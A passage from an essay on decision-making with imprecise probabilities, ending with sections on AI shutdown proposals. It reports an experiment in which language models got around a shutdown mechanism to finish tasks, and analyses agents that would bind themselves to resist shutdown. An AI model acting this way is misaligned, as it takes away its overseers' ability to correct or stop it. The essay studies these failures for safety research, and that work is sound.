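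Elga notes that *resolute choice* theorists disagree. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen hold that an agent should sometimes carry out a plan even when doing so doesn't serve its desires at the time, because agents that keep their plans do better overall. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) describes how an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility can avoid dominated plans in this way. But the agent's choice at a given point then depends on parts of the decision problem that it has already passed, so it can't work backwards from the end and solve each part separately. The paper also describes whether the agent's later selves would cooperate as a fundamental problem.

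An agent with a credal set can keep a plan more easily than this suggests. If a plan is best according to some member of the set, whatever remains of it is still best according to that member after the agent conditions on what it has learned. So the plan never calls for an act that is worse than an alternative according to every member. After the agent declines A, for example, B has positive expected value on some of its probabilities and negative expected value on others, and the plan only settles a choice that they leave open. Elga's argument shows at most that rationality doesn't require Sally to accept B. It doesn't show that an agent can't use its plan as a tie-breaker, and using it that way is enough to collect the money.

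In July 2026 Vasco Grilo, who agrees with Elga, posted a summary of Elga's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, and commenters took up this issue again. One of them, Evan, argued that the agent needs no special rule. If it knows that B is coming, it has four options. Both beats Neither in every state, and any option except Neither may make sense. He conceded that this is close to *Sequence*, but thought that an agent that chose B only would not then decline B, because it would have to believe that B only is better than Both.

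Replying for Grilo in Elga's defense, the language model Claude wrote that this belief presupposes a ranking the imprecise agent lacks, and pointed out that the agent has already decided about A by the time it faces B. The reply is right about the ranking. An agent with probabilities from 0.1 to 0.8 doesn't rank taking only B above taking both, so it needs some other reason to follow through, such as a tie-breaker that favors its existing plan.

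Evan also accepted that an agent without advance notice might decline A, then decline B, and regret it. He attributed this to a lack of information. But no prior justifies both refusals, so a Bayesian that declines A accepts B even if the offer comes as a surprise. Advance notice matters only to an agent whose choices may each fit a different prior.

Another participant suggested that the agent accept A. It will then end up with either A only or Both, and neither of these is dominated, so it doesn't have to trust its later choice about B. Sud's rule also has the agent accept A, though Sud constructs a more elaborate series of choices that he thinks imprecise agents will find harder to handle. The drawback is that the agent must accept A, although only some of its probabilities favor doing so. An agent that can rely on itself to follow a plan doesn't need this precaution and can still choose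 B only.

### Bargaining among the members

A similar dispute concerns artificial agents. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed giving AI systems incomplete preferences so that they won't resist being shut down. In 2023 John Wentworth and David Lorell replied in *Why Not Subagents?* that such an agent has an incentive to commit itself to more complete preferences. Wentworth had earlier defended the opposite view, but Nate Soares persuaded him that he had overlooked contracts.

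Their example is a pair of people who must share a pizza and swap it for another only if both agree. David gives mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy utilities of 1, 2 and 3, and John gives them 2, 3 and 1. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but David likes anchovy most and John likes it least. Suppose that half the time they start with mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and half the time they start with anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap and David vetoes the second, so they eat mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time. David's average utility is 2 and John's is 1.5. If they agree in advance to give up these vetoes, they eat anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, which raises David's average to 2.5 and John's to 2.

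The agreement may need a random element. If the offer of pepperoni for anchovy comes three times as often as the other offer, giving up both vetoes lowers David's average from 2.5 to 2.25, so he won't agree. But if John gives up his veto and David gives up his with probability 1/3, they eat anchovy as often as before and sometimes eat pepperoni instead of mushroom. David's average rises to 2.75 and John's rises from 1.25 to 1.5.

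Wentworth and Lorell argue that this works whenever preferences are *strongly incomplete*, meaning that the agent prefers one option to another and doesn't rank a third against either. Any other preferences already fit a utility function. They conclude that an agent whose strategy is not dominated must be a utility maximizer.

Elga's bets could be treated as a bargain among the members of a credal set in the same way. The member that gives H a probability of 0.8 would veto A, and the member that gives it 0.1 would veto B. If both give up their vetoes, the agent takes both bets, which together have an expected value of $5 according to each member, instead of getting nothing.

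Wentworth and Lorell describe their argument as intuitive rather than fully rigorous, and they list several gaps. The two people in the argument, John and David, ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign the contract. It also assumes that both have the same beliefs about which offers will come. That is a serious limitation for credal sets, whose members disagree about probabilities. Suppose David expects ten offers of pepperoni for anchovy for every offer of anchovy for mushroom, while John expects equal numbers. David will sign only if his probability of giving up his veto is at most a fifth of John's, but John will sign only if David's probability is at least half of John's, so no contract of this kind satisfies both. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance between the two might repair the argument.

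### Petersen's rule and "trammelling"

Sami Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, argues that an agent can avoid dominated plans without completing its preferences. His rule, *Dynamic Strong Maximality*, builds on one by Richard Bradley. Bradley's rule eliminates every option that the agent likes less than some other option, and then every option that it considers exactly as good as an eliminated one. Petersen applies this to whole plans and adds that, among the plans that are now acceptable, the agent must pick one that was not worse than any of the others at an earlier point.

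The added condition keeps the trader from earning anything from the cycle. Option x pays $100 if H is true, x+ pays a dollar more in either state, and y pays a sure $45. The agent starts with x+, and the trader offers y for it and then x for y. The agent may accept y, since y has the higher expected value on some of its probabilities and x+ on others. But the condition then forbids it to accept x, because it could have kept x+.

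Petersen proves that an agent that follows the rule never ends up with a plan that is worse, by its own preferences, than another it could have carried out. This holds if the agent looks ahead and re-plans at each step, provided the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. If the agent instead predicts its own later choices and works backwards from the end, the result holds without that condition. The proofs assume precise beliefs, so the gaps in the agent's preferences come from its values. Elga's case suggests that the idea carries over to credal sets, since the rule would likewise exclude Neither and permit the other three plans.

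Petersen then considers whether the rule makes the agent behave more and more as though its preferences were complete, which he calls *trammelling*. In the trader example, the agent doesn't rank x and y, but once it has passed up x+ for y, it must refuse x. A Bayesian who preferred y to x+ would also refuse x.

Petersen and Eric Chen argue that this is not a change in the agent's preferences if the agent knows the structure of its decision problem. They picture a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but both options were permissible when it set out. On their view, the agent made its arbitrary choice at the start and is only carrying it out.

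Petersen relies on theorems for the case where the agent comes across continuations it had not considered. If these bring no new outcomes, the agent's choices remain as open as before. If they do, the agent may lose some freedom, but only up to a limit. When outcomes fall into classes such that the agent ranks every pair within a class but no pair across classes, it always remains free to choose among the best outcomes of the different classes.

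This limit doesn't apply to bets under a credal set, because such bets don't fall into separate classes. With probabilities from 0.1 to 0.8, the agent ranks both the $100 ticket on H and a sure $45 above a sure $5, but it doesn't rank the ticket against the $45. Trammelling can therefore go further. If the agent turns down the ticket at $30 and remembers this, it can't buy one later at $50, because buying at $30 would have left it better off whether or not H is true. At first it could buy or refuse at any price from $10 to $80, but now it has that choice only from $10 to $30. Each remembered choice can narrow the range again, but it doesn't restrict choices about unrelated events.

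Wentworth commented on Petersen's article that, for the purpose of shutting an AI down, he doesn't care about the difference between what an agent must do and what it actually does. As he understands the rule, the agent picks a permissible plan at the start and then behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. He argued that the rule therefore moves all of the trammelling to "timestep zero" rather than preventing it.

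Wentworth is right about choices within a single plan. By the complete class theorem, an agent that has chosen the plan "A only" acts from the first step like a Bayesian with a probability of 0.4 or less. Petersen's distinction also matters less for an agent with a deterministic tie-breaker, because the tie-breaker settles in advance which permissible plan the agent will carry out. But the implied preferences hold only within the plan, or for as long as the agent remembers what it passed up. The agent can still bet on Tuesday as if it had a different prior if it treats that bet as a separate problem.

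### Which prior?

In a 2024 exchange under Anthony DiGiovanni's question about imprecise probabilities, a commenter named Kaarel argued that theorems such as Wald's strongly favor expected-utility maximization, and that nothing comparable favors credal sets with the unanimity rule. He thought a sequential version of the unanimity rule either allows dominated plans or amounts to permitting anything as long as the agent ends up looking like an expected-utility maximizer. He believed Thornley's and Petersen's rules were of the second kind, which he considered unhelpful to anyone who wants an agent that behaves differently from an expected-utility maximizer.

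DiGiovanni answered that the theorem shows only that an undominated policy is consistent with maximizing expected utility for some distribution. It doesn't show that the policy conflicts with the unanimity rule, and it doesn't identify the distribution or guarantee that there is only one. Elga's bets support this. The theorem rules out Neither, which the unanimity rule already did, and it matches each of the other three plans to at least one prior without favoring any plan. Both maximizes expected utility for every prior from 0.4 to 0.6. To get more advice, the agent would have to choose a prior first, and it has imprecise beliefs because its evidence doesn't single one out.

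Kaarel replied that if the rule makes the agent behave like an expected-utility maximizer, the remaining distinction is purely psychological. That would be enough for an objection about safety, provided the prior stayed the same. But a designer who wanted to replace the agent with a Bayesian would need to know which prior to give it. On Monday, the credal set, the tie-breaker and the list of plans together determine that prior, which is 0.4 or less. On Tuesday, a Bayesian with that prior would turn down the bet that the agent accepts.

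## An agent that judges each option by its worst case

An agent that compares whole plans still needs a tie-breaker for the plans that the unanimity rule leaves unranked. The *worst-case rule*, which economists call maxmin expected utility, ranks almost all options. The agent calculates an option's expected utility under every member of its credal set, values the option at the lowest result, and chooses the option with the highest value. If its probabilities for H run from 0.1 to 0.8, a ticket that pays $100 if H is true has an expected payoff between $10 and $80, so the agent values it at $10. It prefers a sure $11 to the ticket and the ticket to a sure $9.

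### From unanimity to the worst case

Gilboa and colleagues show that this rule is one way of completing the unanimity ranking. Two conditions connect what their agent can justify with what it eventually chooses:

- *Consistency*: if the agent can justify ranking f at least as high as g, its choices also rank f at least as high as g.
- *Caution*: if f is a sure thing and the agent can't justify ranking g at least as high as f, its choices rank f at least as high as g.

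Suppose the justified ranking follows unanimity. Suppose also that the ranking behind the agent's choices is complete, transitive and continuous, never places an option below another that is worse in every state, and doesn't change when the agent mixes the same sure thing into both options. Then consistency and caution both hold if and only if the choices follow the worst-case rule, with the same set of probabilities and the same utility function as the justified ranking. In *Objective rationality* (2016), consistency lets both rankings share a utility function, and caution makes them share a set of probabilities.

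Gilboa and colleagues also consider a slightly stronger condition, *default to certainty*, under which the agent strictly prefers the sure thing in such cases. They describe it as adding a "tie-breaking" rule. With this condition, the argument is short enough to give for the $100 ticket on H. Suppose the agent finds the ticket exactly as good as a sure amount c.

1. If c were above $10, the member with the lowest probability would value the ticket below c. The agent couldn't justify ranking the ticket as high as c, so it would strictly prefer c.
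2. If c were below $10, every member would still value the ticket at $10 or more. By consistency the agent would find the ticket at least as good as a sure $10, which is better than c.

Both cases contradict the assumption, so c is $10. The same reasoning gives every option its worst-case value.

An agent that follows this rule meets every condition of the theorem on completions except independence, so the theorem doesn't imply that the agent is a Bayesian with one prior.

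Gilboa and colleagues call caution a much more demanding assumption than consistency and note that many people find the resulting rule too extreme. Without caution, the agent may apply the worst-case rule to a smaller set inside the original one, which would make it less cautious but still require a set. For example, if it used the range from 0.3 to 0.6, it would pay up to $30 for the ticket.

### The prior changes with the option

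The agent values a $100 ticket on H at $10 and a $100 ticket on not-H at $20, because the highest probability of H is 0.8 and so the lowest probability of not-H is 0.2. The two tickets together pay $100 whatever happens. A Bayesian would value the first ticket at $10 if they gave H a probability of 0.1, and the second at $20 if they gave H a probability of 0.8.

Suppose the agent gets two unrelated offers on different days, a ticket on H for $11 and a ticket on not-H for $21, and declines both. Compared with buying, declining the first ticket leaves it $89 worse off if H is true and $11 better off if H is false. Declining the second leaves it $21 better off if H is true and $79 worse off if H is false. Together, the refusals leave it $68 worse off either way, so no prior rationalizes both.

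What the agent will pay also depends on what it already owns, provided it applies the rule to its total holdings:

| Agent already holds | Most it pays for a ticket on H | Most it pays for a ticket on not-H |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10 | $20 |
| A ticket on H | $10 | $90 |
| A ticket on not-H | $80 | $20 |

When the agent holds a ticket on H, its worst case is worth $10. Adding the other ticket guarantees it $100, so it will pay up to $90 for it. A Bayesian with utility linear in dollars would pay the same price in every row.

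The agent that declines a trade whenever its probabilities disagree won't sell a ticket on H for any price up to $80. The worst-case agent will sell it for $10.01, because that is more than the ticket's worst case of $10.

As long as the agent learns nothing new between trades, a trader can't lead the worst-case agent into a sure loss. The agent never accepts a trade that lowers the worst-case value of its total holdings, so a series of trades can't lower it either. But the agent can miss a sure gain. If someone offers it each ticket for $45 and the second offer comes as a surprise, it refuses both and misses $10. If it knows both offers are coming, it buys both, which is consistent with Chandler's proof that a foresighted worst-case agent accepts at least one of Elga's bets.

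### Ellsberg's urn

The urn with 30 red marbles and 60 blue or yellow ones comes from Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 challenge to expected utility theory. The popular choices are red over blue and "not red" over "not blue". If all four bets pay $100, a Bayesian who thinks all three colors equally likely is indifferent in both cases, so she could make the same choices. Indifference can't explain those choices if the two popular bets pay only $99. In the next table, the credal set contains every probability for blue from 0 to 2/3.

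| Bet | If red | If blue | If yellow | Expected payoff over the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $99 | 0 | 0 | $33 |
| Blue | 0 | $100 | 0 | 0 to $66.67 |
| Not red | 0 | $99 | $99 | $66 |
| Not blue | $100 | 0 | $100 | $33.33 to $100 |

The worst-case agent takes red over blue ($33 against $0) and not-red over not-blue ($66 against $33.33). Let r, b and y be a Bayesian's probabilities for the three colors. The first choice requires 99r ≥ 100b, and the second requires 99(b + y) ≥ 100(r + y). Since r + b + y = 1, adding the two gives 99 ≥ 100, so no Bayesian can make both choices. This is true for any number of red marbles, so it also applies to a Bayesian who doubts the description of the urn.

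The agent has also given up a dollar, because the bets on red and not red together pay $99 whatever the color, and the bets on blue and not blue together pay $100. The same thing happens with a much smaller set of probabilities, as long as the lowest probability for blue is below 0.33 and the highest is above 0.34.

*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes an experiment to test whether people's choices call for more than one prior. In the experiment, 154 subjects repeatedly divided money among three securities, each of which paid off in one of three states. As with the urn, subjects knew that one state had probability 1/3 but didn't know how the other two divided the remaining 2/3. The paper scores how closely each subject's choices fit a theory, where a score of 0.9 means that inconsistent choices wasted 10% of the budget.

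| Theory | Subjects scoring above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, with all three states equally likely | 28.6% |
| The same single prior, but any reasonable attitude to risk | 44.8% |
| Upper limit for theories with many priors | 68.2% |

Sets of probabilities don't explain all of the gap between the first and last rows, because dropping expected utility while keeping one prior already raises the share to 44.8%. A set could add at most the remaining 23 points. Dembo and colleagues also fitted a model that weights the worse and the better of the two unknown states separately, and the best fit gave the worse state only slightly more weight. The worst-case rule would produce this result with a narrow set around equal probabilities, whereas a set running from 0 to 2/3 would give the worse state all the weight.

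### The case for equivalence

The $1 loss disappears if the agent treats the two urn choices as one problem. There are four combinations of bets:

| Combination | Expected payoff if blue has probability b | Lowest over the set |
|---|---|---|
| Red and not red | 99 | $99 |
| Blue and not blue | 100 | $100 |
| Red and not blue | 133 − 100b | $66.33 |
| Blue and not red | 66 + 100b | $66 |

The agent now takes blue and not blue. A Bayesian who assigns probability 1/3 to red and between 0.33 and 0.34 to blue would make the same choices.

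Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, generalizes the point. The theorem matches undominated plans to priors. A "Waldian", someone who follows Wald's approach, may have preferences that conflict with expected utility but always chooses as though maximizing it. This holds even for Wald's own minmax rule, which chooses the plan whose greatest expected loss is smallest. In a later paper, Kuzmics and two co-authors state the conditions more fully. The agent must be able to randomize among its options and must commit to whatever the random device selects.

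The Bayesian double can be found with a *least favorable prior*, which is the member of the credal set under which the best available option is worth least. Suppose the agent, with probabilities for H from 0.1 to 0.8, may choose a free $100 ticket on H or a free $100 ticket on not-H. Taken alone, the tickets have worst-case values of $10 and $20. If the agent instead takes the ticket on H with probability t and the other ticket otherwise, its expected payoff at probability p is

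100[tp + (1 − t)(1 − p)].

At t = 1/2, the expected payoff is $50 for every p. A larger t lowers it at p = 0.1, and a smaller t lowers it at p = 0.8, so the worst-case agent tosses a fair coin.

A Bayesian with probability p expects the larger of 100p and 100(1 − p) dollars. This amount is smallest at p = 0.5, the least favorable prior, where it is also $50. A Bayesian with that prior is indifferent between the tickets, so may toss the coin too. The two figures agree because of John von Neumann's minimax theorem. When the agent can randomize and its credal set is closed and convex, the most it can guarantee equals the least that a Bayesian with a prior in the set could expect. The worst-case agent's choice then maximizes expected utility under the least favorable prior.

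But the least favorable prior depends on the menu. Suppose the ticket on not-H pays only $50. The larger of 100p and 50(1 − p) is smallest at p = 1/3, where each ticket has an expected value of $33.33. The agent takes the ticket on H with probability 1/3 and the other with probability 2/3, which guarantees an expected $33.33. A Bayesian would choose that mixture only with a prior of exactly 1/3, and would toss the fair coin in the first problem only with a prior of exactly 1/2.

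If the set ran from 0.6 to 0.8 instead, the least favorable prior in the first problem would be 0.6, and the agent would take the ticket on H. So Kuzmics's result supports the objection for any single problem, however large, that the agent treats as a whole, but the matching prior again depends on the set and the menu.

### Tossing a coin and abiding by it

The coin removes the uncertainty about H only if the agent averages over the coin before taking the worst case. Heads gives the agent the ticket on H, with a worst case of $10, and tails gives it the ticket on not-H, with a worst case of $20. An agent that finds these worst cases first and then averages them values the toss at $15. An agent that first averages over the coin for each p values the toss at $50.

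Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, trace the second calculation to the standard framework in economics, which assumes that the unknown state resolves before the random device does. They note that the order doesn't affect expected utility, but the standard order rules out some plausible patterns of choice.

The agent also has to accept the result of the toss. Once the coin has landed heads, the agent holds a ticket with a worst case of $10 and would rather toss again. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2024) point out in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* that it could keep tossing forever, and might end up with the bet it was trying to improve on.

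They tested this with an urn of 49 white and 51 red balls and a second urn of 100 balls, each green or yellow in an unknown mix. Students could win $10 by betting on white, green or yellow. Betting on white wins 49% of the time, and it isn't the best bet under any prior, because either green or yellow must have a probability of at least 50%. Some students could also have someone else toss a coin to choose between green and yellow for them. This wins 50% of the time whatever the second urn contains, so a worst-case agent with this option would never bet on white. Without the option, the agent would bet on white if its set of priors were wide enough.

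Some students also watched short videos. One explained that the coin option wins half the time whether the ball is green or yellow. Another explained that, once the coin has landed, nobody knows the chance of winning. Each of the 364 students made one choice, and the table gives the share that bet on white.

| Videos | Without the coin option | With the coin option |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 37% |
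| First only | 27% | 29% |
| Second only | not run | 41% |
| Both | 58% | 23% |

With no video, the coin option made no significant difference to the share betting on white. After both videos, it reduced that share from 58% to 23% (p < 0.001), although Kuzmics and colleagues chose this comparison only after seeing the data. The evidence that the videos themselves changed behavior in the predicted direction is weaker. With the coin option, the share betting on white fell from 37% with no video to 23% after both (p = 0.057). Without the coin option, it rose from 45% to 58%, but this change is not statistically significant.

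They infer that at least 23% of the students made choices that no standard model of aversion to unknown odds allows, and that at most 35% (58% minus 23%) fit such a model but not expected utility. They think this second group would want someone else to toss a coin, since its members can't satisfy themselves that they have chosen at random and kept to the choice.

Randomization can also enter an experiment through payment, since researchers often have subjects make several choices and then pay out one of them at random. *Randomize at your own Risk* explains how this can hide a subject's aversion to unknown odds. If a coin decides which answer counts, a subject who bets on green in one question and on yellow in another has a 50% chance of the prize whatever the urn contains. A worst-case subject who treats the whole session as one problem may therefore answer like a Bayesian. Most experimenters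 still pay this way and have had mixed success in measuring the aversion, which suggests that some subjects consider each question separately. To avoid hiding the aversion, Kuzmics and his co-authors asked only one question.

Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, more directly tested the idea of choosing a whole plan. They used the same two urns but told subjects that they would first see two draws, with replacement, from the urn with the unknown mix. Before the draws, each of the 27 subjects specified a bet for every possible pair of colors. The experimenter carried out these instructions, so nobody could change their bets after seeing the draws.

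The most common plan, which 13 subjects chose, was to bet on green after two greens, yellow after two yellows, and white after a mixed pair. But green-then-yellow and yellow-then-green are equally likely for any mix of balls, so a subject can use the order of a mixed pair in place of a coin flip. Betting on green after green-then-yellow and on yellow after yellow-then-green wins half the time when the pair is mixed, against 49% for white.

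Altogether, 18 of the 27 subjects (67%, 95% confidence interval 46% to 83%) chose plans that do worse than some other plan for every mix that includes both colors. A worst-case agent that considered every possible mix would choose a plan that wins at least half the time, and that plan would also be best for a Bayesian whose prior treats green and yellow alike.

Kuzmics and colleagues doubt that models such as the worst-case rule best explain how people bet on Ellsberg's urns. Of the 17 subjects who bet on white after a mixed pair, 15 said they would also have bet on white without any draws, so the same habit probably explains both choices. This is a reason to doubt that the rule describes people, but it doesn't show what an agent that follows the rule would do.

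### Paying to avoid free evidence

A precise Bayesian never pays to avoid free information, a theorem that *Trust the Evidence* (Molinari 2023) credits to I. J. Good. The Bayesian can always ignore the news and act as it would have without it, so choosing the best act after each possible piece of news cannot lower its expected utility.

A worst-case agent can violate this. Let F be the event that a fair coin, unrelated to H, lands heads. The agent's probabilities for H run from 0.1 to 0.8, but every member of its set gives F a probability of 0.5. Someone offers it a ticket that costs $40 and pays $100 if F occurs. The expected gain is $10 under every member, so the agent buys.

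Now suppose that, before it decides, the agent will learn whether F and H match, meaning that both are true or both are false. If p is the probability of H, a match has probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5. The probability of F after learning of a match is

0.5p / 0.5 = p,

and after learning of a mismatch it is 1 − p. So after a match the agent's probabilities for F run from 0.1 to 0.8, and after a mismatch from 0.2 to 0.9. Philosophers call this spreading *dilation*. The ticket's worst-case value is now $10 or $20, both below the price, so the agent declines whatever it learns. It has lost an expected gain of $10. If it foresees this, it will pay up to $10 not to hear the news.

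None of its members would pay anything. A Bayesian who gives H a probability of 0.1 would decline after a match and buy after a mismatch, for an expected gain of $25. One who gives H a probability of 0.8 would do the opposite and expect $20, and one at 0.5 would buy either way and expect the same $10 as before. Declining after a match requires a prior of 0.4 or less, and declining after a mismatch requires one of 0.6 or more, so no single prior is consistent with both refusals.

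The next table shows how this depends on the set, with the same rule throughout.

| Range of p(H) | After a match | After a mismatch | Lowest expected gain if told | Most the agent pays not to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.8 | declines | declines | 0 | $10 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | declines | buys | $5 | $5 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | buys | buys | $10 | 0 |

The tie-breaking rule also matters. The agent that declines whenever its probabilities disagree would also pay to avoid the news, because buying the ticket has a higher expected value than ending up without it under every probability in its set. An agent with the widest set that accepts unless every probability favors declining would buy the ticket after either piece of news, so it would have no reason to pay.

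Molinari discusses a similar puzzle about the unanimity rule, which permits but doesn't require an agent to pay to avoid free evidence. He reports Bradley and Steele's partial defense that, under a sequential version of the rule, the agent may always accept free evidence too. In his own defense, he argues that an agent values evidence if it treats its better-informed self as an expert, whatever it would choose, and that agents with credal sets do so under suitable definitions of trust. This may answer the objection that agents with imprecise beliefs don't respect evidence, but the worst-case agent still pays to avoid it.

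Committing in advance removes the problem. Before the news, the agent can choose among four plans:

| Plan | Expected gain | Lowest over the set |
|---|---|---|
| Buy whatever the news | 10 | $10 |
| Buy only after a match | 50p − 20 | −$15 |
| Buy only after a mismatch | 30 − 50p | −$10 |
| Never buy | 0 | 0 |

The worst-case agent chooses to buy whatever the news. A Bayesian whose probability for H is between 0.4 and 0.6 would also choose this plan. Because the news no longer affects what the agent does, the agent won't pay to avoid it.

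To keep to the plan, the agent has to buy when, applying the rule afresh, it would decline. After a match, the ticket's worst-case value is $10 but its price is still $40. An agent that expects to reconsider therefore needs some way to bind itself, such as paying for the ticket before it hears the news. Greinecker and Kuzmics use limit orders in this way and note that investors without them would try to avoid information.

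Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff propose an alternative in which the agent carries out the plan that was best at the outset. This agent needs no commitment device, but like a resolute chooser it can answer the same offer differently depending on its past. An agent that had planned for the ticket buys it for $40 after a match, while one that learned of the match before anyone mentioned a ticket turns down the same offer.

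## An agent that defers to people when its probabilities disagree

Some researchers hope that incomplete preferences can lead AI systems to leave certain decisions to people, including whether to switch the system off. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) cites an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes got around a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

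Neither of the two most developed proposals gives the AI a credal set. Elliott Thornley wants to give it incomplete preferences, and Benavoli and his co-authors want it to recognize that people have incomplete preferences.

### Agents that are neutral about when they shut down

An agent that pursues a goal usually has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't pursue the goal afterwards. Thornley proves in *The Shutdown Problem* that an agent with complete preferences will often have a reason either to avoid shutdown or to bring it about. Suppose the agent earns money for its user and has three possible "lives", or *trajectories*: a short one, a long one that earns $1 and a long one that earns $2. To be useful, it must prefer the $2 trajectory to the $1 trajectory. If it is indifferent between the short trajectory and the $1 trajectory, then because its preferences are complete, it must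 prefer the $2 trajectory to the short one. If it is instead indifferent between the short trajectory and the $2 trajectory, it must prefer the short one to the $1 trajectory. In both cases it has a reason to influence when people shut it down.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, a condition he calls POST. Such an agent prefers more money to less when two trajectories are equally long, but no amount of money makes it prefer a long one to a short one. He defines preference by behavior, so that an agent prefers X to Y if it reliably chooses X and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. Chance therefore settles the choices its preferences leave open. He rejects a rule of sticking with the status quo, partly because some menus have no obvious status quo.

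An agent that chose at random between allowing and resisting shutdown would be dangerous. Thornley replies that a capable agent never chooses between definite lengths of time before shutdown. Whatever it does, it should give shutdown at each time at least a little probability, because an agent that updates by conditioning can never come to believe something it gave zero probability. Its options are therefore lotteries over the same lengths, and POST allows it to rank those. He also expects that a competent agent with no preference between several outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely, just as someone who has no preference among the flavors on an ice-cream wheel won't slip the seller a dollar to bias it.

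Together these conditions imply *neutrality*, which means that the agent never pays to shift probability between trajectory lengths. In one of his examples the agent cares only about paperclips, and resisting shutdown costs it one:

| Option | Paperclips if it shuts down early | Paperclips if it shuts down late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
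| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each time of shutdown, and it allows shutdown because doing so yields one more paperclip in both cases. The argument works only if resisting uses up some resources, and Thornley thinks it almost always will.

Neutrality doesn't settle whether to make an investment that pays off only if the agent keeps running, since the investment is worse given early shutdown and better given late shutdown. With some further conditions, Thornley derives a stronger rule, Neutrality+, under which the agent adds up an option's expected utility given each length and ignores how likely each length is. This rule ranks every pair of options that the agent will face once deployed. The gaps in its preferences therefore matter during training, but they leave no choices for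 a tie-breaker to settle after deployment.

He also describes the agent's Bayesian double, an expected-utility maximizer that behaves the same way because it is certain it can't affect its chances of shutdown at each moment. He would still rather train the preferences than instil that false belief, because the belief may be hard to instil reliably and the agent may discover that it is false. If the agent doesn't discover this, it may revise its other beliefs to fit, including its beliefs about physics.

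The double matches the agent only one decision at a time. Suppose the agent gets good news and must choose whether to allow shutdown. If it allows shutdown, it earns $1 and has a 20% chance of running for an extra step, in which it earns another $5. If it resists, the chance of the extra step rises to 80%, but it loses the first $1 whenever it gets that step. With the extra step, it earns $6 if it allowed shutdown and $5 if it resisted. Without the extra step, it earns $1 whichever it chose, so it allows shutdown.

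Now suppose it chooses before the news, when there is an even chance of bad news. After bad news it runs the extra step but earns only $1 in total. If it runs the extra step, it earns on average $1.83 if it plans to allow shutdown and $2.78 if it plans to resist. It would therefore bind itself to resist, although it wouldn't choose to resist once the good news arrived. A Bayesian that conditions never needs to bind itself against its later choice. Thornley acknowledges that neutral agents violate independence in this way. He expects the problem to stay small because binding itself uses up the agent's resources, and because the way that uses the fewest will usually be obvious to the people watching. To avoid money pumps without completing its preferences, the agent must also stick to its plans, as under Petersen's rule.

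The training method reduces the agent's reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length. The agent can't observe or remember the lengths it chose before, so it can vary them only by choosing at random. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents this way in gridworlds, which are small simulated mazes, and that the agents became nearly as useful and as neutral as possible. The claim that a highly capable system trained this way wouldn't give anything up to delay its shutdown still rests on Thornley's argument.

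### A robot that is unsure what people want

Benavoli and colleagues study a game in which a robot tries to maximize a person's utility but doesn't know what that utility is. After learning from the person's choices, it can carry out a new act, keep the status quo, or *defer*, which lets the person decide between the two.

Suppose the act is worth $20 to the person if H is true and −$10 if it is false, and not acting is worth nothing. The robot gives H a probability of 0.5, so acting is worth $5 on average. A person who knows whether H is true will approve the act if it is true and veto it otherwise, so deferring is worth $10 on average. If the robot were certain of H, acting and deferring would both be worth $20. But if the person wrongly vetoed one good act in ten, deferring would be worth only $18, and the robot would act without asking.

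Benavoli and colleagues prove a more general version. If the person is rational, deferring is never worse than the alternatives. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the robot defers only if it is uncertain about the person's utility. An earlier conference paper, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon's *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), reaches the same conclusion. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned a randomly generated utility function from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred, while robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

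The robot is a precise Bayesian whose uncertainty is an ordinary probability distribution. The person, not the robot, has incomplete preferences, and she may judge options by several conflicting utilities. If she has to choose anyway, she may weight those utilities differently on different occasions. Her choices then look like mistakes to the robot, and a robot without uncertainty stops deferring to her. If she is instead allowed to say that the options are incomparable, the earlier result holds again, and deferring to a rational person is never dominated.

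But an option that is never dominated may not be the best one. Suppose the act gains 20 on one of the person's utilities and loses 10 on the other. In this model she keeps the status quo unless the act is better, so deferring gives (0, 0) and acting gives (20, −10). Neither dominates the other. Benavoli and colleagues say that the robot then remains undecided and takes no action. Inaction is a default here, and a robot that acted by default would not violate dominance either.

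They also answer critics who say that AI systems should learn with sets of probabilities. In their view, a robot can use precise Bayesian learning even when the person it is learning about has imprecise beliefs.

| | Thornley | Benavoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What is incomplete | The AI's preferences about when it shuts down | The person's preferences |
| The AI's beliefs | Precise probabilities | Precise probabilities about the person's utility |
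| What settles unranked choices | Chance | The robot takes no action |
| Evidence | Proofs, and small agents in gridworlds | Proofs and simulations |

### The set and the default

An agent with a credal set can also defer because the probabilities in the set disagree about whether to act. Suppose that acting alone gains $20 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise, and that deferring to people gains nothing. If p is the probability of H, acting has an expected gain of 30p − 10 dollars, which is positive when p is above 1/3. If some probabilities in the set are above 1/3 and others are below it, the agent follows a default, either "defer" or "act".

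| Range of p | Expected gain from acting | Default "defer" | Default "act" |
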